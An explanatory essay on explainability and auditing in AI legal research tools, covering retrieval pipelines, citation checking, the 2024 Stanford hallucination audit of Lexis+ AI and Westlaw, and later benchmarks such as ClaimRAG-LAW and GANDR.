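# Explainable and auditable AI for legal research

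## How a legal research system finds sources and writes an answer

Legal research means finding the statutes, court rules and past decisions relevant to a legal question. In the United States, most lawyers do it in one of two commercial databases, Westlaw (owned by Thomson Reuters) and Lexis (owned by LexisNexis). In late 2023, both companies began selling tools that take a question in ordinary English and return a written answer with citations. These tools use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system first retrieves passages from a collection and a language model then writes an answer from them.

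Explainable AI is the study of how to show people why an AI system produced a given output. A system is auditable if it keeps enough records for someone to check its work later. The meaning of both terms for a legal answer depends a lot on how the system produces that answer, so it helps to follow one question from start to finish.

*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) includes this question, slightly reworded here: "I lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs. Do I have 30 days to appeal?" The deadline is in Rule 4 of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure, and the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, posts the current text as *Rule 4. Appeal as of Right* (2026). Rule 4(a)(1)(A) gives the losing side in a civil case 30 days from the entry of judgment, "except as provided in" several other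 paragraphs. One of those, Rule 4(a)(1)(B), gives every party 60 days if any party is the United States or a federal agency. The Department of Veterans Affairs is a federal agency, so the answer is 60 days. (Certain motions after judgment, such as a motion for a new trial, start the clock later, and the district court can extend the time for good cause.) Someone who was told 30 days might decide on day 40 that it is too late to appeal, when 20 days remain.

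### Splitting documents into passages

Before users ask questions, the system's builders split every document into passages, the pieces of a case, statute or guide that the system stores, retrieves and cites as single units. A crude way to do this is to start a new passage after a fixed number of characters or tokens (the word fragments that language models process).

This is a serious problem for statutes because, as Singh, Tripathi and Singh (2026) point out in *StrucChunk*, an exception makes little sense apart from the rule it qualifies. Paragraphs (A) and (B) of Rule 4(a)(1) total roughly 800 characters, so a 1,024-character passage could hold both if the cut fell in the right place. If the cut falls between them, the passage with the 30-day deadline still contains the words "except as provided in Rules 4(a)(1)(B)", but the 60-day deadline is in another passage, which the search may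 not retrieve.

Singh and colleagues instead split the text at section boundaries, start each passage with a label naming its law, chapter and section, and copy in the text of provisions that the section refers to. They tested this on 501 questions about India's code of criminal procedure. The right section appeared among the first five results for 80% of the questions, up from 56%, and they credit the splitting with 88% of the gain. On the civil procedure code, the same method raised that figure only from 16% to 26%, so good splitting is far from enough. They measured only retrieval, not the answers a model would write from the results.

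Another option is to use bigger passages. Zhao, Taranukhin and colleagues (2026), in *CanLegalRAGBench*, tried sizes from 1,024 to 8,192 characters on Canadian court decisions and found that larger ones generally did better, though this varied with the model. *Long-Context Long-Form Question Answering for Legal Domain* (2026) describes a compromise of searching small passages, then retrieving the larger section that each belongs to.

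A reader of the final answer could already ask: *what was missed?* An exception that the cut separated from its rule is one candidate.

### Searching by word and by meaning

The next step turns text into numbers. An embedding model converts each passage into a vector, which is a long list of numbers (3,072 of them in the system just mentioned), in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The question gets a vector too. The system then compares the question's vector *q* with each passage's vector *p*, usually by the cosine of the angle between them:

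cos(*q*, *p*) = (*q* · *p*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*p*‖)

A value closer to 1 means a closer match. Many systems run an older keyword search alongside this vector search. The standard method, BM25, scores a passage by the words it shares with the question and gives rare words more weight.

The two searches fail in different ways on the veteran's question. Rule 4(a)(1) refers to "a United States agency" and does not contain the words "Department of Veterans Affairs". Keyword search cannot connect the two phrases, though vector search might. The user's phrase "30 days" also matches the wrong paragraph word for word.

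A common way to combine the two lists is reciprocal rank fusion. Each passage gets a score from its position in each list:

score(*p*) = 1 / (60 + keyword rank) + 1 / (60 + vector rank)

Suppose Rule 4(a)(1)(B) ranks first in the vector search but is missing from the keyword list. Its score is 1/61, or about 0.016. A mediocre passage ranked 20th on both lists scores 2/80, or 0.025, so it ranks above the rule. This happens because the formula favors passages that both searches return, even if neither search ranks them highly.

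The evidence on whether to combine keyword and vector search is mixed. Singh and colleagues favor combining them because lawyers often search for an exact section number, which vector search handles poorly. Zhao and colleagues tested 46 configurations on 532 Canadian questions and found that the combination did worse than vector search alone because keyword search was so weak. Keyword search found 19% of the relevant decisions in its first ten results, compared with 46% for the best configuration. Both papers could be right, because the Canadian questions mostly describe a person's problems, and Zhao and colleagues removed questions that hinted at the source document, which left little for keyword search to match.

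A legal research system can retrieve a source for a poor reason. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who does not exist. The tool returned a real case by a different judge. The researchers think it probably retrieved this case because the short order used the word "judge" nine times and the plaintiff's name was William Luther.

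### Re-ranking

The first search is fast but rough, so many systems sort its results again with a re-ranker, a model that takes the question and one passage together and scores the passage's relevance. In the *Legal-DC* (2026) pipeline, the first search returns 20 passages and the re-ranker keeps five.

Re-ranking often helps, but not always. Zhao and colleagues got consistent gains when the re-ranker and the embedding model came from the same family, and uneven gains otherwise. Singh and colleagues cite a test on contracts and privacy policies in which a general-purpose re-ranker lowered the share of relevant text among the first 64 results from 61% to 48%.

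Vendors also rank on factors besides how closely texts match. *How Lexis+ AI Delivers Trustworthy Linked Legal Citations* (Wellen, 2024) lists a boost for recent material, a check for important cases and courts, and signals from Shepard's, the LexisNexis citator (a service that shows how later cases and laws have treated an authority). So a passage's rank may depend as much on its date or court as on its content.

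A highly ranked passage can be on the right topic but not fit the facts of the user's question. When one question in the Canadian set described an ex-partner who kept coming into the user's home, two of the systems returned a case in which police entered a murder suspect's trailer without permission. Both texts are about entering a home uninvited, but with the roles reversed. Similarly, a decision about two companies fighting over a 30-day deadline looks like an excellent match for the veteran's question.

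If the system ranked Rule 4(a)(1)(B) sixth but kept only the top five passages, a reader could not tell from the answer that the rule had been left out. Finding out requires an audit trail, which is a stored record of the searches, passages, model versions and checks behind an answer.

### Writing the answer

The system then puts the remaining passages, the question and some instructions into the prompt, which is the text the language model receives. The instructions in *Legal-DC* are to select the relevant passages first and then answer from them. Magesh and colleagues compare answering from retrieved passages to an open-book exam, and answering without retrieval to a closed-book one.

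The model still has what it learned in training, though. Johnston's *Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG)* distinguishes this "parametric memory", which is expensive to change, from a database that the vendor can update often. The two can conflict. Magesh and colleagues warn that a model's training data may contain far more text about a general rule than about a special one, and that the model may follow the general rule even when the special one is in its prompt. The appeal deadline looks like such a case. The U.S. Congress' *Appeal Time Clarification Act of 2011* records that the time to appeal is 30 days for "most civil actions". A model could write "30 days" even with Rule 4(a)(1)(B) in its prompt.

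As it writes, the model adds citation markers that link each sentence to a passage, so the reader can open the passage and check whether it supports the sentence. The reader has to check each proposition, meaning a single checkable statement, separately. The rule supports "Rule 4(a)(1)(A) sets a 30-day period" but, as Taranukhin and Shwartz observe, it does not support "You have 30 days," even though both statements could carry the same citation.

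Reading a cited passage can show whether it supports a sentence, but not whether the model used it to write that sentence. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "The capital of Germany is Berlin" with a citation to a document that contains the same fact. The model may have taken the fact from the document, or it may have produced the fact from training and then attached a matching document, which the paper calls post-rationalization. The output is identical either way. Some systems write the whole answer first and look for citations in a second search, so the citations cannot reflect how the model produced each sentence.

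### Links and citator checks

After the model writes its answer, the software checks the citations. Wellen describes a step that confirms the cited cases are real. According to LexisNexis (2025), Shepard's gives no link to a citation it has not verified. LawSites' *LexisNexis Expands Lexis with Protégé* (2026) reports a newer feature that flags any citation LexisNexis cannot match to its own sources, whether a lawyer or an AI wrote it.

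Checking whether a case is still good law is harder than checking that it exists. In *United States v. Ronald Conner* (Higginbotham, 2018), a man appealed 43 days after an order in a contempt proceeding that grew out of a tax summons. Under *Brumfield*, a 1999 decision of the same court, he had 30 days, even though the United States was a party to the underlying suit. The court first dismissed his appeal as late, then reconsidered, held that *Brumfield* could not stand after the 2011 amendments to Rule 4, and gave him 60 days. A research tool that still cited *Brumfield* for the 30-day deadline would be citing a real and relevant case that used to be right. The court also noted that another circuit had apparently never abandoned the decision that *Brumfield* followed, so the answer may depend on the circuit.

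Citators can miss outdated law when a case has not been overturned itself but relies on a decision that has. In a test by Magesh and colleagues, Lexis+ AI stated an abortion-law standard that the Supreme Court had overruled. It cited a case that described the old standard but had not been overturned, and that case carried a positive Shepard's symbol. LexisNexis has since added an "At Risk" signal for cases that rely on an overruled decision, which seems well suited to this problem.

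None of these checks would stop the wrong answer to the veteran. Rule 4(a)(1)(A) exists, the link works, and the rule is in force.

### Research agents repeat the loop

Newer products run the whole sequence many times. Thomson Reuters (2025) describes its Deep Research agent as a system that plans, searches, reviews the results and changes course, using Westlaw's citator and subject index as well as plain search. Zhao and colleagues tested a simpler version, called iterative retrieval, in which the model drafts an answer, the system uses the draft as the next search query, and the cycle runs three times.

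This could help the veteran a lot. An agent that retrieves paragraph (A) can follow the words "except as provided in" to paragraph (B), search for whether the Department counts as an agency, and then ask the user when the court entered judgment. But a draft that already contains "30 days" makes a poor query for finding the 60-day deadline, and every extra round of searching adds passages, rankings and choices that someone may later want to check. Thomson Reuters' marketing piece *What true deep research looks like* promises a log of the questions the agent explored, the sources it consulted and how it reached its conclusions. A list of searches is fairly easy to verify, but an account of how the agent reached a conclusion is harder, since it may come from the same model that wrote the answer.

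### What explanations are for

People want explanations for different reasons. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) lists learning, testing whether the explainer has things right, correcting the explainer, assigning blame, and justifying or persuading. For a legal answer the aims come down to something like this:

- **Checking an answer.** The veteran's lawyer wants to know whether "30 days" is right before she repeats it.
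- **Finding a fault.** The vendor's engineers want to know whether the search missed paragraph (B) or the model wrote "30 days" with paragraph (B) in its prompt.
- **Contesting a result.** Someone who disputes the deadline needs a rule and a reason to argue with.
- **Adjusting trust.** A law firm wants its lawyers to rely on the tool more when it is right and less when it is wrong. Magesh and colleagues found false or misgrounded answers (misgrounding is citing a real source for a proposition it does not support) from 17% to 33% of the time in three commercial tools, so blanket trust would have been a mistake in 2024.
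- **Assigning responsibility.** If the client gives up a good appeal on day 40, somebody will ask whose fault it was, and courts have already sanctioned lawyers for filing invented cases.

The lawyer can do her checking with the text of Rule 4 and no knowledge of the software. The engineers need the logs.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities of explanations that people often confuse. A plausible explanation convinces its reader, while a faithful one accurately reflects how the model reached its output. They consider this confusion dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning. An explanation that is convincing but unfaithful may be the worst case.

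Jacovi and Goldberg argue that asking people to rate explanations can only measure plausibility, since anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Better decisions by users do not prove that an explanation is faithful to how the model works either. For example, a tool could highlight random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would quickly learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights would not show how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any explanation is perfectly faithful, and would rather measure faithfulness by degree.

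Measuring it remains difficult. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that makes the same distinction, treats this as an open problem because researchers cannot observe the model's process directly and their indirect tests rely on different assumptions.

A citation is faithful if the model actually used the cited source to produce the statement, even if the statement is wrong. If the model took "30 days" from paragraph (A), a citation to paragraph (A) is a faithful explanation of a wrong answer. A citation to paragraph (B) for "60 days" is plausible and legally right, but it is unfaithful if the model produced that answer from training and attached the citation afterwards. Wallat and colleagues note that much of the research on cited answers uses "faithfulness" differently, to mean that the cited document supports the statement. That property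 is citation support, and it doesn't depend on how the model produced the statement.

There are four competing views of what an explanation of the veteran's answer should be. The simplest is that it should give a source for each proposition, so that anyone can open Rule 4(a)(1)(B) and find the 60-day deadline. The second is that it should record whether retrieval or generation failed, so that someone can trace a wrong answer of "30 days" to the step that caused it. The third is that it must accurately describe what the model used, even when the cited source supports the sentence. The fourth is that a lawyer needs a legal justification, which is an authority that exists, applies to a suit against a federal agency, is current, has the status claimed for it and supports the deadline given.

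## The view that an explanation is a source supporting each proposition

The veteran's lawyer wants to know whether the deadline is 60 days. If the answer cites Rule 4(a)(1)(B) beside the deadline, she can settle the question by reading one sentence of the rule. On this view, she doesn't need to know how the model came up with the number.

Lawyers already treat each other's work this way. A partner reading a junior associate's memo looks up the authorities in it and rarely asks how the associate found them. A deadline cited in the memo binds the court because it is in the rule, and no account of the associate's thinking, or of a model's, could give it more authority.

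The view also suits products that outsiders cannot inspect, because a lawyer who can't look inside Lexis+ AI can still read the cases it cites. Magesh and colleagues complained that legal AI companies published few details about their models and no benchmark results. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GANDR*, argue that an answer in a field like law is useful only as far as a reader can verify each proposition against the source cited for it. In their view, a lawyer's next task after getting an answer from an AI tool is to verify it, not to explore.

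On this view, a cited source must support the proposition it is cited for, not merely exist. A lawyer can discover that a case is invented by looking it up, but she has to read a real case to discover that it doesn't support the proposition. For this reason, *AI on Trial*, a summary of the Magesh study from Stanford's AI institute (HAI), suggests that this second error, called misgrounding, may do more harm than inventing cases.

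### What vendors meant by a linked citation

Vendors sold the first legal research tools partly on their citations. According to Magesh and colleagues, LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Casetext, which Thomson Reuters bought for $650 million, wrote that its CoCounsel assistant "does not make up facts" because it answers from known sources or not at all. Mike Dahn, head of product management for Westlaw, said in an interview that RAG "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero".

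These promises are narrower than they sound, because they don't cover whether the linked source supports the sentence that cites it. In LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024), Jeffrey Pfeifer of LexisNexis explained that "linked" means the user can open the reference through a hyperlink. Dahn's next sentence in the interview was about made-up case names and statutes.

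Magesh and colleagues object that, by this definition, a tool that linked to *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question would have hallucination-free citations. That seems a fair objection to the slogan, but the links are still useful because they take the lawyer to the page where she can finish the check.

### Checking an answer one proposition at a time

The check begins by splitting the answer into propositions. "You have 60 days because the Department of Veterans Affairs is a federal agency" contains at least two, one about the deadline and one about the Department. Each has to make sense alone, so a pronoun like "it" must be replaced with what it refers to. Careless splitting can turn a true statement into a false one, for example by separating "you have 60 days" from "unless the court extends the time".

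The checker then follows each citation to a passage. Software can do this with certainty because the identifier either matches a stored passage or doesn't.

The last step is to judge whether the passage entails the proposition, meaning that anyone who accepts the passage must also accept the proposition. Researchers usually allow three outcomes: entailment, contradiction, and neutral, which means neither of the other two. A program needs a language model for this step, and the model can make mistakes.

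Two standard measures summarize the results:

citation recall = propositions that their citations fully support / all propositions that need support

citation precision = citations that support their proposition / all citations

If a proposition has several citations, the checker reads them together to measure recall, because one passage may give the deadline and another may show that the Department is an agency. To measure precision, the checker reads each citation separately.

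Suppose a tool gives the veteran an answer made up of these four propositions:

| Proposition | Citation | Does the passage support it? |
|---|---|---|
| The general deadline to appeal in a federal civil case is 30 days from the entry of judgment. | Rule 4(a)(1)(A) | Yes |
| If a federal agency is a party, every party has 60 days. | Rule 4(a)(1)(B) | Yes |
| The Department of Veterans Affairs is a federal agency. | Rule 4(a)(1)(B) | No |
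| The district court can extend the time for good cause. | None | No citation to check |

Two of the four propositions have full support, so citation recall is 50%. Two of the three citations support their propositions, so citation precision is 67%.

Every proposition in this answer is true. The third lacks support because Rule 4(a)(1)(B) doesn't name the Department. Citing the statute that established the Department would fix it, and citing the paragraph on extensions would fix the fourth. With both changes, the answer would score 100% on both measures.

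Low recall leaves the lawyer with research to do, and low precision means she will waste time on sources that don't help or, worse, trust them without looking. A system's builders can improve one while lowering the other. If they remove every doubtful citation, precision goes up, but the unsupported sentences are still in the answer and recall goes down.

Something like this may have happened with Westlaw's tool. Magesh and colleagues noticed that it sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. They suspect that the tool added citations after writing each sentence and suppressed any case with a red flag in Westlaw's citator. In one answer, an uncited sentence about the powers of courts of equity matched the language of a Missouri decision that the state's supreme court had overruled on that issue. Without the citation, a lawyer lost the best chance of noticing that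 the sentence was wrong.

### The Stanford audit of 2024

Magesh and colleagues checked three commercial products by hand, using 202 questions: 80 on general legal research, including some from bar exams; 70 on points that differ between courts or had recently changed; 22 that contained a false premise; and 30 on simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. They registered the questions publicly before the test so nobody could accuse them of choosing questions to make the tools look bad. They ran Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI in March and April 2024, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research in late May.

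The researchers first checked whether each answer was correct, and counted it as incorrect if it contained any inaccurate information. For correct answers, they then checked whether the key propositions had citations, and called an answer "misgrounded" if a cited source did not support its proposition. Their results class a response as "hallucinated" if it was either incorrect or misgrounded. A response was "incomplete" if the tool refused to answer, or answered correctly without citing anything for its key propositions. It was "accurate" only if it was correct and the cited sources supported its key propositions.

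Their idea of misgrounding is a little broader than a lack of citation support, because it includes citing a source from the wrong jurisdiction, even if its wording matches the claim. Their test is therefore harder to pass than most in computer science, which check only whether the answer is supported by the passages the model received.

One of three people graded each answer first. A fourth person then regraded 48 answers without seeing the earlier grades and agreed on 85.4% of them. That gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.77. (Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, and 1 is perfect agreement.)

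| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 41–42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19–20% | 62% | 17% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI both hallucinated in about 17% of their answers. However, Ask Practical Law AI searches only a library of guides and articles by Thomson Reuters' own lawyers, and most of its answers were incomplete. Excluding incomplete answers, it hallucinated about 45% of the time, compared with about 21% for Lexis+ AI.

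Later papers quote the study's range differently. In "17% to 33%", 17% is the figure for Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI, and 33% is the figure for Westlaw's tool. Stanford HAI put Westlaw at "more than 34%", a difference that probably comes from rounding or regrading. Qian and colleagues give the range for commercial legal products as 17% to 43%. Magesh and colleagues report no legal product at 43%, and that figure may be for GPT-4, a general-purpose model they tested for comparison without a legal database.

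These rates are per answer, so a single bad proposition makes the whole answer count as hallucinated. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI and 175 for Ask Practical Law AI. Longer answers contain more propositions that can be wrong, and they take longer to check.

Reading the cited sources would expose many of the errors. Westlaw's tool said the court in *Doo v. Packwood* had found a ban on a grocery store potentially unenforceable, but that court had reversed such a finding. It also said a court had recognized players' intellectual property in the game Second Life, but the cited passage only described what the defendant company had announced. Lexis+ AI presented the California case *Arturo D.* as good law and cited the decision that overruled it. A lawyer will find these mistakes if she reads the cases carefully, but a skim would show only that the names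 and topic are right.

How much it helps to read the cited case depends on what caused the error. In the Magesh and colleagues preprint, reasoning errors contributed to 61% of the Westlaw tool's hallucinations and poor retrieval to 20%. For Lexis+ AI, the figures were 28% and 47%. An error can have several causes. Reading the cited case is a good way to catch a misreading of it, but it helps much less if the search never found the right case.

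### How the vendors replied

Both companies objected to the first version of the study, which did not yet cover Westlaw's tool. According to LawSites, Thomson Reuters complained that the researchers had used Practical Law for primary law research, which was not its intended use. Daniel Ho, one of the researchers, answered that the company had turned down three requests for access to Westlaw's tool. Thomson Reuters then granted access, and Westlaw's tool hallucinated almost twice as often as Practical Law's.

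Pfeifer told LawSites that LexisNexis' own analysis showed a much lower rate of hallucination, though the article gives no figure. He said that the researchers had taken a "wider position" on what counts as a hallucination, and that an upgrade in late April had addressed many of the problems. The dispute is probably mainly about that definition, because a citation to a real case that doesn't support the proposition still fulfills a promise of working links, but not a promise of support.

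The upgrade is also a reasonable point, especially now, because these figures describe three products in the spring of 2024 and both companies have since released newer ones. The questions were also deliberately hard. Magesh and colleagues do not present 17% or 33% as the share of bad answers in everyday use, which only the vendors could estimate. They tested whether RAG had solved hallucination, as the advertising suggested, and it clearly had not.

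### Errors per proposition and errors per answer

Newer work counts both kinds of error. *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) introduces ClaimRAG-LAW, a set of 317 questions with reference answers. There are 149 questions in English about the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and 168 in French about Luxembourg's civil code. Software generated the questions and answers from the legal texts, and a legal expert reviewed them all.

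The study tested eight systems, each pairing one of two search methods (BM25 keyword search or E5 vector search) with one of four language models. None of the systems was a commercial product. An automatic checker split each answer into propositions and looked for support for each one in a reference answer and in the ten passages retrieved by the search. A proposition counted as hallucinated if the checker found support in neither.

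In August 2026, the same researchers published a closer analysis of the results, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*. For each of the two laws, the system with the lowest rate per proposition and the one with the highest were these:

| System | Law | Propositions per answer | Hallucinated propositions | Answers with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
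| BM25 + GPT-5 | GDPR | 17.9 | 1.5% | 20.1% |
| E5 + Llama 3.1 8B | GDPR | 9.2 | 9.5% | 48.3% |
| BM25 + GPT-5 | Civil code | 7.5 | 1.2% | 8.3% |
| BM25 + Llama 3.1 8B | Civil code | 6.1 | 17.9% | 45.8% |

The first row shows how far apart the two rates can be. An error rate of 1.5% per proposition sounds excellent, but the answers contained about 18 propositions each. If errors fell at random, the share of answers with at least one would be

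1 − (1 − 0.015)^17.9 ≈ 24%

The actual share of answers with errors was 20%, a little lower because some answers had several. A lawyer would therefore check 18 propositions at a time and find nothing wrong in four answers out of five. It is unclear whether people stay alert through work like that.

The figures probably understate how often a lawyer would find that a citation doesn't support its sentence. The checker accepted support from any of the ten retrieved passages, so it tested groundedness. A lawyer follows the citation beside the sentence, which may lead to a passage that doesn't support it even when another of the ten does.

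Das and colleagues also report a stricter rate that counts only propositions that the evidence contradicts. For the GPT-5 system on the civil code, 8.3% of answers contained a hallucinated proposition of any kind, but 16.6% contained a contradicted one. Contradicted propositions are a subset of hallucinated ones, so the two figures must rest on different comparisons, perhaps one with the retrieved passages and the other with the model answer. The strict rates are hard to use until the researchers explain the difference.

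Results also differ on questions with false premises. Das and colleagues found high hallucination rates on these questions in a separate set of 142 handwritten questions, whereas the tools in the Stanford audit did best on them. The samples are small (22 such questions in the audit and 13 in ClaimRAG-LAW), and the Stanford researchers gave credit for a refusal that mentioned finding no relevant sources, which may account for some of the difference.

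### How reliable are automatic checks?

Magesh and colleagues considered automating the checks in their audit but decided against it. They found that language models could not reliably distinguish a case's holding, the part that binds later courts, from other remarks in the opinion. A model might therefore approve a proposition that rests on a passing comment. The reason for an error was also often outside the cited document, for example in a later case that had replaced it.

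ClaimRAG-LAW provides some evidence on how well the parts of the check work. Software extracted 968 propositions from generated answers, and a legal expert accepted 838 of them (87%) as correct. Das and colleagues report that automatic checking had particular trouble with contradictions, which are the errors a lawyer would most want to catch. However, only 31 of the accepted propositions contradicted the source, which is a small sample for testing a checker.

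Qian and colleagues built the check into the system that writes the answer. Their system, GANDR, works as follows:

1. A search retrieves eight passages for the question.
2. A language model called the Drafter writes an answer in a fixed order that lawyers use for memos: conclusion, rule, explanation, application, and the conclusion again. It has to attach a passage identifier to every claim in the explanation and application.
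3. A simple pattern-matching program checks the format.
4. A second model call, the Critic, receives the question, the passages and the draft, but not the Drafter's reasoning. It splits the explanation and application into propositions and marks each one as supported, partially supported, unsupported or miscited.
5. If the format is right, the answer goes to the user with the Critic's verdicts attached. If not, the Drafter tries again. After three failed rounds, the system returns the answer marked as failed.

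The Critic works from the same material a human reader would have. Qian and colleagues withheld the Drafter's reasoning from it because a model that has just read an argument for a conclusion may approve that conclusion too readily. The separation is only partial, since both roles use the same underlying model and may miss the same errors.

In a test, GANDR and five other systems answered 185 questions, all using the same language model. Under the "strict" measure, an answer was correct only if an LLM judge found that it reached the right conclusion and every citation in it matched a passage that the search had returned. GANDR got 70.8% right. The best of the others, a single model given the same memo format and told to check its own work, got 59.5%. A plain prompt got 38.4%, and two off-the-shelf systems with several cooperating agents got 21.6% each, mostly because they produced citations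 that matched no returned passage.

The name "strict" is slightly misleading because the measure tests only whether each citation leads to a real passage, which is the resolving step described above. It does not test entailment, so an answer can pass even if none of the cited passages supports its proposition.

The lead over the best rival also has little to do with the Critic. GANDR accepted the first draft in 98.6% of 925 runs, and rewriting never turned a failed draft into a passing one. Qian and colleagues say the audit provides a record of verdicts for each answer and a rule that stops bad drafts from going out silently, but they don't claim that it improves accuracy. They add that the Drafter's instructions differed from the rival's, which may explain part of the lead. The lead shrank with stronger models. With GPT-5.4, GANDR scored 80.0% and the rival 76.8%.

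The rule for stopping bad drafts is also limited because it depends only on the format check. It caught 13 badly formed answers but would let through a well-formed answer full of unsupported propositions. In a test where acceptance instead required 95% of propositions to be judged supported, strict accuracy dropped to 48.1%. Almost every draft went back for rewriting, and the rewrites were worse than the originals.

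This leaves the verdicts themselves as the useful product, provided that they are right. Two people with legal training labeled 148 propositions without seeing the Critic's verdicts. They agreed with each other on 131, and Qian and colleagues compared the Critic with them on those. As a simple alarm for weak support, it did fairly well:

- **Precision was 0.80.** Of the propositions that the Critic flagged, 80% really did lack full support.
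- **Recall was 0.88.** The Critic flagged 88% of the propositions that lacked full support.
- **F1 was 0.84.** This is the harmonic mean of the other two, 2 × 0.80 × 0.88 / (0.80 + 0.88).

The Critic chose the same label as the annotators, out of four, only 45.8% of the time, with a kappa of 0.275. It performed worst on "miscited", which was the right label for 15 of the 35 propositions that received it. A flag can give a lawyer a reason to check a source, but the type of flag isn't reliable enough to be given much weight.

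She should also be careful with propositions that have no flag. The reported figures imply that the Critic marked 35 of the 131 propositions as supported, and that the annotators thought 11 of those, nearly a third, lacked full support. The sample is small, so the true rate could be much lower or higher, but these results suggest that a missing flag doesn't reliably indicate full support.

The recall of 0.88 also depends on how the researchers chose their sample. They took equal numbers of propositions from each of the four labels, so the Critic had flagged three quarters of them. If it instead flagged 20 propositions out of 100, with the same error rates, it would catch about 16 weak propositions and miss about 25 among the 80 it marked as supported, for a recall of around 40%. Qian and colleagues also caution that the annotators were collaborators on the project and judged only the propositions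 that the Critic had split out, so nobody counted any that it had dropped.

### What the check leaves out

Even a perfect checker would examine only what is in the answer. Suppose a tool gives the veteran only this sentence, citing Rule 4(a)(1)(A): "The general deadline to appeal in a federal civil case is 30 days from the entry of judgment." The rule supports the sentence, so citation recall and citation precision are both 1/1, but the veteran still comes away with the wrong deadline.

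A careful checker would have rejected "You have 30 days", but it would accept an accurate statement of the general rule. An answer can therefore mislead even when every sentence in it is accurate.

Magesh and colleagues describe a Lexis+ AI answer about a Missouri law that made sleeping on state-owned land without permission a misdemeanor. The answer cited *Byrd v. State*, which discusses the law, but did not mention that the court in *Byrd* had struck it down. If a checker compared the answer's statement about the law with only the passage describing it, the checker would probably find support, because the ruling appears elsewhere in the opinion.

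ClaimRAG-LAW gives an idea of how much answers leave out, because it compares them with model answers. On the GDPR questions, the retrieved passages supported 92.4% of the propositions written by the system that combined BM25 with GPT-4, but its answers covered only 77.7% of the propositions in the model answers. On the French questions, the passages supported 76.1% of the propositions written by the weakest BM25 system, which used Llama 3.1 8B, and its answers covered 45.5% of those in the model answers. Das and colleagues call the share of supported propositions faithfulness, but it is a measure of groundedness, since it only compares the answer with the passages.

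Some of the missing material never reached GPT-4. For the GDPR, the passages retrieved for the system contained 82.2% of the propositions in the model answers, so retrieval missed nearly a fifth of what a good answer needed.

These counts depend on having a model answer to compare with, which a lawyer researching a new question does not have. Most audits do not fill this gap. Magesh and colleagues graded an answer as correct if it contained accurate information that only partly addressed the question, so their 65% for Lexis+ AI may include answers that left out something important. The source texts for GANDR's test questions were already in its search index, so Qian and colleagues present it as a way to keep citations in order when somebody has supplied the authority, rather than as a test of open-ended research.

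The same difficulty arises whenever the right answer is that something does not exist. One question in GANDR's test was whether a marketing agreement covered the ownership of intellectual property. The draft answer was that it did not, with a citation to a clause about sharing revenue. The Critic correctly marked the proposition as unsupported, since a clause about revenue can't establish what the other clauses leave out. But no other single clause could establish it either, so someone would have to read the whole agreement to confirm the answer.

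Legal research often ends in the proposition that no later case changes the rule, or that no exception applies. The veteran's lawyer can check "60 days" against one paragraph of Rule 4. But to rely on it, she also has to believe that nothing else in the rule or the case law shortens the period, so she needs to know what the system searched, found and discarded.

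## The view that retrieval and generation must be audited separately

Suppose a tool tells the veteran that he has 30 days, and his lawyer reports the mistake to the vendor. The wrong answer looks the same whether retrieval or generation failed, but the repairs are very different. If the search never returned Rule 4(a)(1)(B), the engineers need to split the rules differently, change the embedding model or retrieve more passages. If paragraph (B) was in the prompt and the model wrote "30 days" anyway, better search won't help, and they should look at the instructions or try another model.

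The lawyer's next step also depends on the cause. If the search failed, she has to search again, because the retrieved passages don't contain the exception. If the model misstated the rule, she already has the right passage and only has to read it.

On this view, an explanation of a legal answer should let someone tell a failed search from a misread passage, and anyone testing a system should measure retrieval and generation (the writing of the answer) separately. A single accuracy score doesn't show which of the two caused the errors. In the Stanford audit, poor retrieval contributed to more of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations than faulty reasoning did, and the reverse was true of Westlaw's tool. Neither company could have worked out which problem to fix first from its overall hallucination rate.

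### Answers grounded in the wrong document

An answer is grounded if the passages given to the model support it, even if they were the wrong passages. Checking the answer against those passages therefore doesn't detect retrieval errors.

In *Automated Call for Action*, Jurkevicius and Hsu (2026) encountered this problem with two coke plants that Tata Steel operates in the Netherlands. The same set of permit conditions covers both plants, but some conditions apply to only one, and all are worded similarly. Their system takes an incident the company has reported, such as a leak, retrieves the conditions that look relevant, and writes a report citing them for environmental inspectors.

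They tested it on 74 incidents from March 2025. With a combination of keyword and vector search, 58.1% of the reports cited a condition that applied only to the other plant. Adding a re-ranker cut the share to 47.3%. They then enlarged the pool of candidates and moved the other plant's conditions to the bottom of the list, which cut the share to zero. The same language model wrote the reports each time.

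A standard automatic score was 0.82 when more than half of the reports cited the wrong plant's conditions and 0.83 when none did. The software labels this score "faithfulness", but it measures groundedness. The material given to the model included the wrong plant's conditions, so a sentence that repeated one of them counted as supported.

The zero error count also calls for some caution. Jurkevicius and Hsu decided which plant each condition belonged to, then used those labels both to sort the conditions and to count the errors. As they point out, this shows that the sorting works but doesn't show that the system picks the right conditions.

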